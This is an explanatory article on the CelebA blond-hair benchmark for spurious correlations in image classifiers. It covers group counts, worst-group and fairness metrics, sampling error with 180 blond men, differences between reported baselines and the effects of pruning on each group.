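# Spurious correlations in image classifiers: the CelebA hair-colour benchmark and why models learn protected attributes

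## The CelebA hair-colour task

In the CelebA hair-colour task, a neural network labels photographs of celebrities' faces as "blond" or "not blond". Researchers study the task because few of the blond people in the photographs are men, so a network can improve its guesses about hair by also using whether the face looks male or female. A network that relies on gender tends to misclassify people who break the pattern, especially blond men.

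A link of this kind is called a *spurious correlation*. In the training data, the attribute that the classifier should predict is statistically linked to another attribute that does not determine it, and the link may not hold in other data. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, give two well-known examples: a classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the image and one that recognised wolves by the snow behind them. They also note that separate research communities study the same failure under different names, such as shortcut learning and the Clever Hans effect, which is named after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to unrelated signals.

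The link between gender and blond hair in CelebA is called spurious because a person's gender has no bearing on whether their hair counts as blond. The term does not imply that the link arose by chance. It rests on more than 160,000 photographs and would very likely appear again in a new batch from the same sources.

### The dataset and the benchmark

Liu, Luo and colleagues (2015) introduced CelebA (CelebFaces Attributes) in *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild*. It contains 202,599 photographs of 10,177 people, taken from an older face dataset called CelebFaces. A professional labelling company marked each photograph for forty yes-or-no attributes, including Blond_Hair, Male, Smiling and Eyeglasses. The images all come from the internet and are available only for non-commercial research, according to the download page, *Large-scale CelebFaces Attributes (CelebA) Dataset*, from MMLAB,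 a laboratory at the Chinese University of Hong Kong.

Liu and colleagues made the CelebA dataset to improve the recognition of facial attributes, not to study bias. Their system reached 95% accuracy on blond hair, but labelling every picture in the official test set "not blond" would give 87%.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues introduced the hair-colour benchmark in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). They needed datasets on which a network could be accurate on average and still fail on a recognisable minority. They chose Blond_Hair from CelebA's forty attributes as the *target attribute*, which the classifier has to predict, and Male as the *bias attribute*, which is spuriously correlated with the target. They called the second hair class "dark", but it consists of every picture without the Blond_Hair label, including pictures of people who are grey-haired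 or bald.

A *group* is the set of all examples that share one combination of target and bias attribute. Two hair classes and two values of the Male label give four groups. *ExMap* (Chakraborty, Sletten and Kampffmeyer, 2024) lists the size of each group in the training set (from which the network learns), the validation set (used to choose settings) and the test set (used to measure the result).

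| Group | Training | Share of training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-blond women | 71,629 | 44.0% | 8,535 | 9,767 |
| Non-blond men | 66,874 | 41.1% | 8,276 | 7,535 |
| Blond women | 22,880 | 14.1% | 2,874 | 2,480 |
| Blond men | 1,387 | 0.85% | 182 | 180 |
| Total | 162,770 | 100% | 19,867 | 19,962 |

The proportions are much the same in the training, validation and test sets. Liu and colleagues split the pictures by person, not at random as Chakraborty and colleagues guess. The training set contains the first eight thousand people, and the validation and test sets contain about a thousand each. A network therefore cannot do well on the test set by remembering a particular blond actor, because nobody in the test set is also in the training set. The split also makes the rare group, blond men, less varied than its size suggests. Each celebrity has about twenty pictures,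 all in the same set, so the 1,387 training pictures of blond men almost certainly show far fewer than 1,387 men. The test set has only 180 pictures of blond men, so each one accounts for more than half a percentage point of accuracy on that group.

The benchmark is still in regular use. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) reports the same training and validation counts seven years later.

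### How strongly gender predicts hair colour

Descriptions of the task usually quote the share of pictures labelled blond that show women, which *Density-Aware Translation of Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot VLMs* (2026) correctly gives as 94% (22,880 of 24,267). This figure makes gender sound like an almost perfect clue, but a classifier has to predict hair colour from the face, and most women in CelebA are not blond. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) reports that 24.2% of the women in the training set are blond, compared with 2.0% of the men.

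The correlation coefficient puts both directions into one number, which is 0 when two attributes are unrelated and 1 when each fixes the other. For two yes-or-no attributes it comes straight from the four counts and their row and column totals:

(22,880 × 66,874 − 1,387 × 71,629) / √(24,267 × 138,503 × 94,509 × 68,261) ≈ 0.31

The correlation between Blond Hair and Male is modest compared with some others in CelebA. *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA* (Park and He, 2026) reports correlations of −0.79 between Male and Wearing Lipstick and −0.67 between Male and Heavy Makeup. The correlation between Male and Wearing Necktie, at 0.33, is closer in strength to the one for blond hair. According to *SwordBench* (2026), 99.76% of the training pictures with a necktie show men. The coefficient is still low because most of the men are not wearing one. Similarly, the correlation for blond hair is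 modest because most women in the dataset are not blond, even though most blond people in it are women.

A network that looked only at gender would do badly at the CelebA hair-colour task, even on average. "Not blond" is correct for 98% of men and 76% of women, so the best guess from gender alone is "not blond" for everyone, which is correct on 85.1% of the training pictures. The rule people tend to have in mind when they talk about the CelebA shortcut, "women are blond and men are not", is correct on only 55.1%.

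Gender is useful only in combination with the hair itself. Suppose a picture is poorly lit and the visible hair leaves a 50% chance of "blond". Men appear in 5.7% of the blond training pictures and 48.3% of the others. A man's face therefore multiplies the odds of "blond" by 0.057/0.483, or about 0.12, and the chance drops to 11%. A woman's face multiplies the odds by 0.943/0.517, or about 1.8, and the chance rises to 65%. (This assumes that blond hair looks the same on men and women, and likewise for other hair.) Because a male face is strong evidence against "blond" and a female face is only weak evidence for it, the errors to look for are blond men whom the network classifies as non-blond.

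Unlike the standard CelebA, an altered version used in *HSFM* (2026) has a near-complete shortcut. It has two rare groups instead of one. The training set contains 100 pictures each of blond men and non-blond women, and 5,000 each of blond women and non-blond men. The rule "women are blond and men are not" is correct on 98% of these pictures, and the correlation coefficient is 0.96. Results from the two versions are not interchangeable.

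Hair colour has an advantage over attributes that correlate more strongly with gender, because blond men are rare enough for a network to neglect but common enough to measure its accuracy on them. *SwordBench* reports that 99.96% of the 6,642 training pictures with a moustache show men. That leaves about three pictures of anyone else, which is too few to measure a classifier's accuracy.

### Bias-aligned and bias-conflicting examples

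Two further terms come from *Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020). An example is *bias-aligned* if a rule based only on the bias attribute would classify it correctly, and *bias-conflicting* if the rule would misclassify it. With the rule "women are blond and men are not", the bias-aligned examples in CelebA are the blond women and the non-blond men, so blond men are bias-conflicting.

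Non-blond women also conflict with the rule, and they are the largest group in the dataset. In total, 45% of the training pictures conflict with it. Nam and colleagues designed the terms for datasets with far fewer conflicting examples. They call a dataset biased when the bias attribute leaves almost no uncertainty about the target, and in their artificial datasets between 95% and 99.5% of the examples are bias-aligned. In CelebA, the uncertainty about whether a training picture carries the blond label, measured as entropy, is 0.61 bits without knowing the gender and 0.52 bits with it, a reduction of about a seventh. Nam and colleagues nevertheless applied the terms to CelebA, describing the correlation between gender and hair colour as high, and later work has kept the terms.

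Not all bias-conflicting pictures in this dataset are rare. The bias-conflicting groups contain 1,387 pictures of blond men and more than 70,000 of dark-haired women, enough for a network to learn that many women have dark hair. Accuracy on blond men alone is therefore more informative than an average over both groups.

### Ordinary training

A neural network for images is a long chain of arithmetic operations with millions of adjustable numbers, called weights. CelebA's pictures measure 178 by 218 pixels, according to the University of Central Florida's dataset page, *CelebA*. With three colour values per pixel, that makes about 116,000 numbers per picture, which the network turns into a probability that the person is blond. A formula called the loss scores this probability against the label. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave the correct answer,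 which is almost zero when the network is confident and right but large when it is confident and wrong. The training program calculates whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the loss, adjusts all the weights slightly, and moves on to the next small batch of pictures.

*Ordinary training* means adjusting the weights to make the average loss over all training examples as small as possible. The technical name is empirical risk minimisation, or ERM. If θ stands for the weights, ℓ for the loss, and xᵢ and yᵢ for the i-th picture and its hair label, ordinary training looks for the θ that minimises

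(1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

The Male label does not appear in this formula. The network learns about gender from the pixels because doing so lowers the loss on hair colour.

For their basic CelebA experiment, Sagawa and colleagues used ResNet-50, a standard image network, pretrained to classify other photographs. Training went through the CelebA training set fifty times, in batches of 128 pictures. On average, a batch contains 56 non-blond women, 53 non-blond men, 18 blond women and one blond man.

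The same proportions govern the average loss, which is a weighted sum of the four groups' own average losses:

0.440 × (non-blond women) + 0.411 × (non-blond men) + 0.141 × (blond women) + 0.0085 × (blond men)

Suppose a change to the weights makes the network more likely to answer "not blond" when a face looks male. Even if this raises the loss on blond men by 1, a large amount, it lowers the average loss as long as it lowers the loss on non-blond men by more than about 0.02, so ordinary training favours the change. The damage would barely show in the usual test score, because the test set has the same imbalance. A classifier that got every blond man wrong and everyone else right would be 99.1% accurate.

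These calculations explain why using gender can help while a network is still unsure about some of the pictures. Hair colour is plainly visible in most pictures, and the calculations do not show what happens once the network can fit all of them.

### Gender as a protected attribute

Gender in a photograph plays the same statistical role as snow behind a wolf, but it is also a *protected attribute*, meaning a personal characteristic, such as gender or race, for which discrimination is restricted by law or considered wrong. Chakraborty and colleagues treat sensitive attributes as a special type of spurious correlation, in which the attribute has no causal bearing on the task. Sagawa and colleagues chose the hair-colour task as a case of a classifier learning associations between its label and demographic information.

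The hair-colour task is a harmless stand-in for decisions in which the same kind of error has consequences. It appeals to researchers because the correct answer is usually visible in the image, so they can count the mistakes. Nam and colleagues mention a case closer to daily life, in which face-recognition software in digital cameras, trained on Caucasian faces, too often judged Asian people to be blinking. Delzer and Bender cite a pneumonia detector that relied on hospital-specific markers on chest X-rays instead of the state of the lungs. How far findings about hair apply to such systems has to be tested. The counts above are one reason for caution, because the strength and direction of the correlation differ from case to case.

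Calling CelebA's Male label "gender" also goes beyond what the data can support. Park and He stress that the label records how somebody classified the person from their appearance, not the person's biological sex or how they identify. The documentation gives little information about who assigned the labels or how they handled unclear cases. In research on this benchmark, "blond men" means pictures with both the Blond_Hair and Male labels.

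Male is also not a single visible feature that a network could detect in one place. Park and He grouped CelebA's attributes by how often they occur together. Blond Hair clustered with Heavy Makeup, Wearing Lipstick, Wearing Earrings, Wavy Hair and Young, while Male clustered with beards, neckties and grey hair. A network that seems to use gender may be responding to any mixture of these attributes.

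## Metrics for reliance on a protected attribute

On the CelebA task, a classifier that misclassifies every blond man but no one else still has an average accuracy of 99.1%. To detect this, researchers have to score the groups separately. They combine the group scores in several ways, which can give very different numbers for the same classifier.

A less extreme, invented classifier shows how far the numbers can differ:

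| Group | Test pictures | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Non-blond women | 9,767 | 96% |
| Non-blond men | 7,535 | 99% |
| Blond women | 2,480 | 85% |
| Blond men | 180 | 45% |

### Accuracy by group

Let Acc(g) be the share of pictures in group g that the classifier labels correctly, n(g) the number of pictures in the group, and n the total.

| Metric | Formula | Invented classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | Σ n(g) × Acc(g) / n | 95.3% |
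| Worst-group accuracy | the smallest Acc(g) | 45% |
| Group-balanced accuracy | (96 + 99 + 85 + 45) / 4 | 81.25% |
| Bias-conflicting accuracy | (96 + 45) / 2 | 70.5% |
| Gap | average − worst group | 50.3 points |

Worst-group accuracy is the standard measure on this benchmark. It counts only the group with the lowest accuracy, so it can rise while the classifier gets worse for most people. If accuracy on blond men rose from 45% to 60% and accuracy on blond women fell from 85% to 60%, worst-group accuracy would rise by 15 points, but average accuracy would fall by 3 points and group-balanced accuracy by 2.5.

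Group-balanced accuracy gives blond men a quarter of the total weight, compared with 0.9% in the ordinary average, but the classifier that misses every blond man still scores 75% on it. The gap distinguishes an uneven classifier from one that is poor on every group. However, a classifier that labels 60% of every group correctly has a gap of zero, so the gap is useful only alongside one of the accuracies.

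### Balanced and bias-conflicting test sets

A balanced test set contains equally many examples of every combination of target and bias attribute. Removing the bias-aligned examples leaves a bias-conflicting test set. CelebA has only 180 blond men to test on, so Nam and colleagues measure accuracy in each of the four groups and average the results with equal weight. Drawing 180 pictures from each group would give the same result on average, but would discard most of the data on the other three groups.

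Researchers who make their own pictures can choose how many belong to each group. For the Waterbirds dataset, Sagawa and colleagues cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto land or water backgrounds. In training, 95% of the birds appear on the matching background. In the validation and test sets, half of each kind of bird appears on each background, so the groups that are rare in training have enough pictures to measure accuracy. Because the test proportions differ from those in training, they compute average accuracy by weighting each group by its share of the training data. They also warn that a balanced validation set makes choosing good settings easier than it would be in practice.

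Nam and colleagues used handwritten digits in which each digit usually has its own colour. Ninety of the hundred combinations of digit and colour conflict with the usual pairing, so balanced and bias-conflicting accuracy are close. An ordinary network scored 50.3% and 44.8% respectively when 99% of the training digits had their usual colour. In CelebA only two of the four combinations conflict, so the two scores can differ more. The lowest scores to expect also differ between the datasets. A classifier that relied only on colour would get 10% on the balanced digits, while one that labelled every woman blond and every man not blond would get 50% on balanced CelebA.

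A third approach is to collect unusual photographs. Nam and colleagues chose six actions that each have a typical setting, such as climbing on a rock wall, and asked crowd workers whether each picture showed that setting. They trained models on the 1,941 typical pictures and tested them on the 654 others. Because the test set has no typical pictures for comparison, a low score could mean either that the model relies on the setting or that the unusual pictures are harder to recognise.

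### Why scores from different papers do not compare

For ordinary training on CelebA, Nam and colleagues report a bias-conflicting accuracy of 52.5%, while Sagawa and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 41.1%. These figures are not directly comparable, because the first averages accuracy on blond men with accuracy on non-blond women, whom classifiers usually get right. If Nam and colleagues' network was right about 95% of non-blond women, its accuracy on blond men was 2 × 52.5 − 95 = 10%, and if it was right about all of them, 5%. Nam and colleagues also scored their networks on the validation set, whereas Sagawa and colleagues used the test set.

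The invented classifier's bias-conflicting score is 70.5% if the two conflicting groups count equally, but 95.1% if every picture counts equally, because non-blond women outnumber blond men by 54 to 1. A paper that reports "accuracy on bias-conflicting examples" therefore has to state which weighting it uses.

The choice of metric can also reverse a ranking. Nam and colleagues compared their method with *group DRO* (group distributionally robust optimisation). Their method trains a network to concentrate on examples that a deliberately biased network gets wrong, while group DRO minimises the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss. On a second CelebA task, recognising heavy makeup, their method scored higher on group-balanced accuracy (66.2% to 64.9%), but group DRO scored higher on bias-conflicting accuracy (50.2% to 45.5%). Nam and colleagues attribute their method's higher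 balanced accuracy to group DRO's aim of improving the worst group rather than the overall balance.

### Equal opportunity and equalised odds

Research on fairness in lending, hiring and similar decisions has its own metrics. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed two that apply directly to the hair-colour task. Let Y be the true label, Ŷ the prediction and A the protected attribute, with 1 standing for "blond". *Equalised odds* requires

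Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = woman, Y = y) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = man, Y = y), for both y = 1 and y = 0

*Equal opportunity* requires this only for y = 1, which in their examples is the favourable outcome, such as repaying a loan.

The hypothetical classifier recognises 85% of blond women and 45% of blond men, a 40-point violation of equal opportunity. It also wrongly labels 4% of non-blond women and 1% of non-blond men as blond, which adds a 3-point violation of equalised odds. This smaller gap involves more people, because the classifier mistakes about 391 women and 75 men for blond, while it overlooks 99 blond men.

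A perfect classifier satisfies both criteria but fails a third, *demographic parity*, which requires the classifier to call equal shares of women and men blond, because 20.2% of the women in the test set are blond and only 2.3% of the men. Equalised odds also has a weakness, since a classifier that calls everyone "not blond" satisfies it exactly, even though its worst-group accuracy is 0%.

### Bias amplification

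*Bias amplification* compares the link between two attributes in a model's predictions with the same link in its training data. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, introduced the measure for models that label activities and objects in photographs. In one of their examples, women made up 66% of the people cooking in the training pictures but 84% in the model's predictions. For an output o, such as cooking, and a demographic group g, they define a bias score from the counts c:

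b(o, g) = c(o, g) / Σ c(o, g′), summed over all demographic groups g′

Bias amplification is the score in the predictions minus the score in the training data. The average over outputs includes only pairs in which g has more than an even share of the training examples, or more than half when there are two groups.

The invented classifier's failure barely affects this metric. Women make up 94.3% of the blond training pictures. On the test set, the classifier calls 2,499 women and 156 men blond, so women make up 94.1% of its blond predictions and bias amplification is −0.2 points. This calculation uses the true Male labels, because a hair classifier does not predict gender. The 75 non-blond men whom the classifier wrongly calls blond largely offset the 99 blond men it misses. The classifier that never calls a man blond gets +5.7 points.

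Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, found further problems. The original formula takes no account of how common each group is. In COCO, a set of everyday photographs with about 2.5 times as many men as women, 56% of the pictures with an oven show men. The formula therefore treats ovens as linked to men, although men appear with ovens less often than chance would predict. The formula also mixes up two kinds of error, predicting the object from the person's gender and predicting gender from the object. For a hair classifier only the first kind matters, and Wang and Russakovsky measure it for each group a with

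Δ = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) − Pr(Y = 1 | A = a)

The metric reverses the sign of Δ for groups in which the label is rarer than chance would predict, and then averages the results. The invented classifier has an amplification of 0.2 points when measured against the true rates in the test set, but −1.9 when measured against the training rates, because 24.2% of the women in the training set are blond and only 20.2% of those in the test set are. Even a perfect classifier would get −2.1 against the training rates. On this task, the choice of reference data affects the result more than the classifier's errors do.

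Bias amplification also depends on the threshold above which a probability counts as a "yes". Wang and Russakovsky adjusted the threshold for gender in the 2017 COCO model so that it predicted "man" as often as men appeared. Amplification fell from 0.040 to 0.001 without retraining.

#### Combinations of attributes

A model can also amplify links that only appear when several attributes occur together. Zhao, Andrews and Xiang (2023), in *Men Also Do Laundry*, give an example from imSitu, a set of photographs of activities. Pictures of unloading mostly show men, and so do indoor pictures, but pictures of unloading indoors mostly show women. Their metric covers every combination m of attributes that occurs in the data:

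(1/|M|) Σ |b_test(m, g) − b_train(m, g)|

Here |M| is the number of combinations, and the sum again includes only pairs with more than an even share in training. A second version of the metric separates the two directions of error, following Wang and Russakovsky.

The absolute value stops increases and decreases from cancelling out. In one of the paper's tests, a model had scores of +0.61 and −0.60 on two attributes, and the older metric was roughly zero. The paper also uses CelebA, with black, blond and brown hair as the groups and 23 other labels as the attributes. When the training data was balanced for each attribute separately, the older metric was 0.6 points, but 27.4 with absolute differences. These figures are not comparable with those for the hair-colour task, because hair colour is the group here instead of the target.

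Taking absolute values hides whether the model strengthened or weakened a link. Tokas, Nair and Kerner (2024), in *DPA*, object to this and to any metric based on counts of labelled attributes. Suppose half the people cooking in a dataset are women, but most of the women wear hairnets and nobody has labelled the hairnets. The counts look balanced, yet a model can still learn to link cooking, hairnets and women.

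An alternative metric, *leakage*, compares how well one model can guess gender from the true labels with how well another can guess it from the classifier's predictions. *Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification* (2026) uses leakage because the metric concerns what a model learns instead of how often it is correct. But a single yes-or-no output gives the guessing models little information. On the CelebA test set, "woman" is the better guess whether a picture is labelled blond or not blond, and the same is true of the invented classifier's predictions. Both guessing models would therefore guess "woman" every time, and leakage measured by accuracy would show no amplification.

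Tokas and colleagues modify leakage so that it separates the two directions and accounts for the bias already in the data. If D is the second model's success with the true labels and M is its success with the predictions, their score is (M − D)/(M + D), which ranges from −1 to 1. A rise from D = 0 to M = 0.05 gives a score of 1, while a rise from D = 0.90 to M = 0.95 gives only 0.03. They consider the first more worrying because the model has introduced a bias that the data did not have.

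### Sampling error with 180 blond men

Every score for blond men on the CelebA test set rests on 180 pictures, and a different 180 would give a somewhat different score. If the true accuracy is p and the test has n independent pictures, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

At 41% accuracy the standard error is 3.7 points, so a 95% confidence interval extends about 7 points either way, from 34% to 48%. At 88% accuracy the standard error is 2.4 points and the interval extends about 5 points either way. For the average over all 19,962 pictures, at 95% accuracy, the interval extends only about 0.3 points either way.

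These margins are probably too small, because the pictures are not independent. Several may show the same man, and a network that misclassifies one is likely to misclassify the others. If each man had five pictures and errors on the same man had a correlation of 0.3, the variance would be 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2 times as large, and the 7-point margin would grow to nearly 11.

The large differences between methods on this benchmark are much bigger than the sampling error. In a comparison by Sagawa and colleagues, ordinary training reached a worst-group accuracy of 47.8% and group DRO reached 88.9%. The ranking of the better methods is less certain. In the same comparison, a simpler method that shows the network each group equally often reached 83.3%, which is 5.6 points, or ten pictures, below group DRO. If each method had been tested on a separate set of 180 pictures, the margin of error on the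 difference would be about 7 points, so the result would not show which is better.

Both methods classified the same pictures, however, which allows a more sensitive *paired comparison*. This uses only the pictures that one network gets right and the other gets wrong, because the rest do not help to decide between them. Suppose that group DRO was right on ten pictures where the simpler method was wrong, and the reverse never happened. Two equally good methods would produce such a one-sided split about once in 500 comparisons. If the split was 25 to 15, they would produce one at least as uneven about 15% of the time. Both splits give the same ten-picture lead, so a table of accuracies cannot distinguish them. Researchers would have to publish the individual predictions or the number of disagreements.

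Training also adds randomness, because two runs with the same settings start from different random numbers and produce different networks. *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts* (2023) reports results for ordinary training on CelebA of 95.33 ± 0.12 on average, 81.18 ± 1.60 when balanced across groups and 44.89 ± 5.30 on the worst group. Wang and Russakovsky trained three types of network five times each to recognise other CelebA attributes. The networks ranked in the same order by average precision, a measure of accuracy, in every run, but their bias scores overlapped too much to rank them. Of the 48 recent fairness papers they surveyed, 25 gave fairness results without error bars.

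Repeated runs reduce the effect of luck in training, but they cannot remove the error from using the same 180 pictures each time. Wang and Russakovsky suggest estimating that error by *bootstrapping*, which means repeatedly drawing new test sets at random from the existing one, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the score. For CelebA, it would be better to draw people instead of pictures, so that all the photographs of one man stay together.

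Measured worst-group accuracy is also slightly too low on average, because it is the lowest of several uncertain scores. If a classifier's true accuracy were 88% on both blond men and blond women, the lower of the two measured scores would average about 87%. This matters most for methods that bring the groups' accuracies close together.

### What the metrics cannot show

A low score on blond men shows that a classifier does poorly on them, but not why. The group may be harder to classify for reasons unrelated to gender, for example if men's hair is shorter and less of it is visible. Difficulty has to be measured separately, for example with K, a statistic researchers have proposed. The labels may also be wrong. If 18 of the 180 men labelled blond were not blond, a classifier that judged every picture correctly would score only 90% on the group.

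Label errors have already distorted results on Waterbirds. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) tested methods on a version with a different mix of species in the rare group. Most did worse than on the original, but group DRO and the paper's own method had higher worst-group accuracy. The paper traces this to three landbird species labelled "waterbird" in the original.

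High scores don't prove that a classifier ignores the protected attribute either. Suppose a blond man's face lowers a network's estimate of "blond" from 90% to 60%. The network has used gender, but its answer is still correct, so no accuracy figure changes. A classifier can even satisfy equalised odds by using the protected attribute explicitly. Hardt and colleagues show how to adjust a trained classifier to meet this criterion by giving each group its own threshold, which requires knowing each person's group.

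Hardt and colleagues also proved that a test based only on true outcomes, protected attributes and scores cannot always tell whether a score uses the protected attribute directly. They constructed two situations in which the best possible score is computed differently. In one, the score adds the protected attribute to another clue. In the other, it uses only a feature that determines the outcome but is more common in one group, as wealth might be for repaying a loan. The true outcomes, protected attributes and scores have the same joint distribution in both situations, so no amount of data would let such a test tell them apart.

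A hair-colour classifier that reads gender from the face and one that struggles with short hair could have the same accuracy on each group, so the metrics above may not separate the two. Distinguishing them takes other evidence, such as changing the face while keeping the hair the same, or examining the network's internals. *Attention IoU* (Serianni, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) takes the second approach, using maps of the image regions the network relies on.

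Bias amplification is also limited because it uses the training data as the standard. Wang and Russakovsky examined COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. They found almost no amplification at nearly every threshold, but a large difference between two racial groups in how often the tool wrongly rated people as high-risk. Its training labels typically come from arrest records, which can reflect unequal treatment, so a prediction that matches them is not necessarily fair.

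## How ordinary training performs on CelebA

After ordinary training, a network typically labels about 95% of CelebA's test pictures correctly but mislabels more than half of the blond men. Several research groups have found this since 2019, using different networks and settings. The accuracy they report for blond men varies widely, partly because "ordinary training" covers a range of procedures.

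### Three training regimes

Sagawa and colleagues tried three versions of ordinary training on a pretrained ResNet-50. The first ran for fifty passes through the data, until the network fitted nearly every training picture. The second used a strong *weight penalty*, which adds λ‖θ‖² to the loss, where ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared weights. They raised λ from its usual value of 0.0001 to 0.1, which kept the network from fitting every picture. The third used *early stopping*, ending after a single pass.

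| Regime | Average, training | Average, test | Worst group, training | Worst group, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifty passes, usual penalty | 100.0% | 94.8% | 99.9% | 41.1% |
| Strong penalty | 95.7% | 95.8% | 40.4% | 37.8% |
| One pass | 91.3% | 94.6% | 14.2% | 25.0% |

After fifty passes through the training set, the network misclassified the hair colour of at most two of the 1,387 blond men in it, but correctly classified only 74 of the 180 blond men in the test set.

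With the strong penalty, the network recognised 68 of the 180 blond men in the test set, which is within sampling error of 74. But it had also failed to learn most of the blond men in the training set. Networks can therefore have similar test scores even when they fit the training set very differently. The strong penalty also gave the highest average test accuracy of the three, so a developer who looked only at the average would have chosen it.

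A single training pass gave the lowest score, 45 of 180. The training score for this run was even lower than the test score, probably because the program counted correct answers during the pass, while the network was still learning. Early in training, then, the network classified nearly every blond man as "not blond".

### Heavy makeup

Nam and colleagues trained a smaller pretrained network, ResNet-18, for fifty passes on two CelebA tasks, both with Male as the bias attribute. The results are averages over three runs, and the bias-aligned column is calculated from the other two.

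| Target | Group-balanced | Bias-conflicting | Bias-aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blond hair | 70.25% | 52.52% | 88.0% |
| Heavy makeup | 62.00% | 33.75% | 90.3% |

In the makeup task, the bias-conflicting groups are men with heavy makeup and women without it. The network was less accurate on these groups than random guessing would be.

One likely reason is that makeup is more closely tied to gender. Park and He report a correlation of −0.67 between Male and Heavy Makeup, while the correlation for blond hair has a strength of only 0.31. If no man in CelebA had the makeup label, a correlation of −0.67 would mean that about two-thirds of the women had it. The rule "women wear heavy makeup and men do not" would then be correct on about 80% of the pictures, compared with 62% for always answering "no heavy makeup". Gender alone would therefore be useful for predicting makeup, though it is not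 for predicting hair colour.

The errors also affect a much larger group than in the hair task, where they fall mainly on blond men. The network's accuracies on the two bias-conflicting groups add up to 67.5%, so it was right about at most 67.5% of the women without heavy makeup, even if it got every man with makeup wrong. On the same assumption, these women make up about a fifth of the dataset.

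Makeup may also be harder to judge than hair colour. Iofinova, Peste and Alistarh (2023), in *Bias in Pruned Vision Models*, inspected CelebA pictures by hand and found it hard to judge lipstick from the mouth alone, without clues such as the person's gender or other makeup. So the two tasks differ in difficulty as well as in the strength of the correlation, and we cannot tell from the comparison how much each contributes.

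### Why reported baselines differ

Papers that propose a remedy usually list ordinary training as a baseline. *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (Hooker, Moorosi et al., 2020) gives the most complete results because it reports error rates for all four groups. Averaged over ten ResNet-18 networks, accuracy was 99.1% on non-blond men, 95.9% on non-blond women, 80.9% on blond women and 37.4% on blond men. Blond men make up 0.9% of the test pictures but account for about 11% of the errors.

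Recent papers sometimes reuse older measurements. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026), for example, lists 40.3% for ordinary training, a figure taken from earlier work.

| Source | Network and training | Average | Blond men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues | Pretrained ResNet-50, fifty passes | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| Sagawa and colleagues | Pretrained ResNet-50, tuned on the worst group | 94.9% | 47.8% |
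| Hooker and colleagues | ResNet-18, about sixteen passes | 94.7% | 37.4% |
| Nam and colleagues | Pretrained ResNet-18, fifty passes | not given | roughly 5–10% (estimate) |
| *HSFM* | Pretrained ResNet-50 | 95.8% | 30.6% |
| Garg and colleagues | Figures from earlier work | 95.7% | 40.3% |

Chance accounts for some of the spread. With a margin of error of about 7 points, scores between 37% and 48% are hard to tell apart. The 25.0% after a single pass and the 30.6% in *HSFM* are too low to explain easily by chance.

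#### Tuning

To reach 47.8%, Sagawa and colleagues tried three penalty strengths and kept the network from whichever training pass did best on the worst validation group. They therefore used the Male label to choose the network, though not to compute the loss. Idrissi and colleagues found that group labels matter more for this choice than for training. A baseline tuned this way already has some of the benefit of group labels, so a remedy will show a smaller improvement over it than over an untuned baseline.

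#### Class balancing

Some researchers first balance the numbers of blond and non-blond pictures, which changes how much evidence a network should need before predicting "blond". In the full training set, non-blond men outnumber blond men by 48 to 1, so the evidence from the visible hair has to favour "blond" by more than 48 to 1 before "blond" is the better prediction for a man. For a woman, the threshold is about 3 to 1.

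*HSFM* describes a training set that keeps all 24,267 blond pictures and an equal number of non-blond ones (11,841 of men and 12,426 of women). The evidence needed to call a man blond falls to 8.5 to 1. For a woman, "blond" becomes the better answer unless the hair favours "not blond" by almost 2 to 1. Balancing the classes should therefore raise accuracy on blond men. But calling a man blond still takes about fifteen times as much evidence as calling a woman blond, and the correlation between gender and hair colour rises from 0.31 to 0.48. So higher accuracy on blond men after class balancing doesn't show that the network relies less on gender.

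*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) compares three ways to balance the classes: discarding pictures from the larger class, repeating pictures from the smaller one, and giving the smaller one more weight in the loss. With Swin-Tiny, a newer type of image network, the choice of method greatly affected worst-group accuracy on CelebA and Waterbirds but barely changed average accuracy. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) lists ordinary training with and without class balancing as separate baselines, which makes the results easier to interpret.

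Class balancing does not explain the low baseline in *HSFM*. If the baseline network was trained on the balanced set, its score on blond men should have been higher than usual.

#### Pretraining and network size

No two results in the table differ only in pretraining, so the table does not show how much pretraining matters. Iofinova and colleagues found that starting from pretrained weights did not improve their networks' average accuracy on CelebA, but accuracy on blond men could still have changed, because they hardly affect the average.

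Network size does not explain the very low result from Nam and colleagues. Hooker and colleagues also used ResNet-18, and their error rates imply a bias-conflicting accuracy of 66.6%, 14 points higher. The two studies differed in training length and in the images used for scoring, among other things, and the cause of the discrepancy remains unclear.

### Effects of compressing the network

Developers often compress a network so that it can run on a phone or another small device. *Pruning* sets most of the weights to zero, while *quantisation* stores each weight less precisely. Hooker and colleagues tested whether compression makes the disparity on CelebA worse. Storing the weights as 8-bit numbers left average accuracy almost unchanged, at 94.65%. Pruning 95% of the weights lowered it from 94.7% to 93.4%, with these effects on each group:

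| Group | Errors before pruning | Errors after pruning | Extra errors on the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-blond women | 4.12% | 4.39% | 26 |
| Non-blond men | 0.93% | 1.39% | 35 |
| Blond women | 19.09% | 26.78% | 191 |
| Blond men | 62.65% | 67.92% | 9 |

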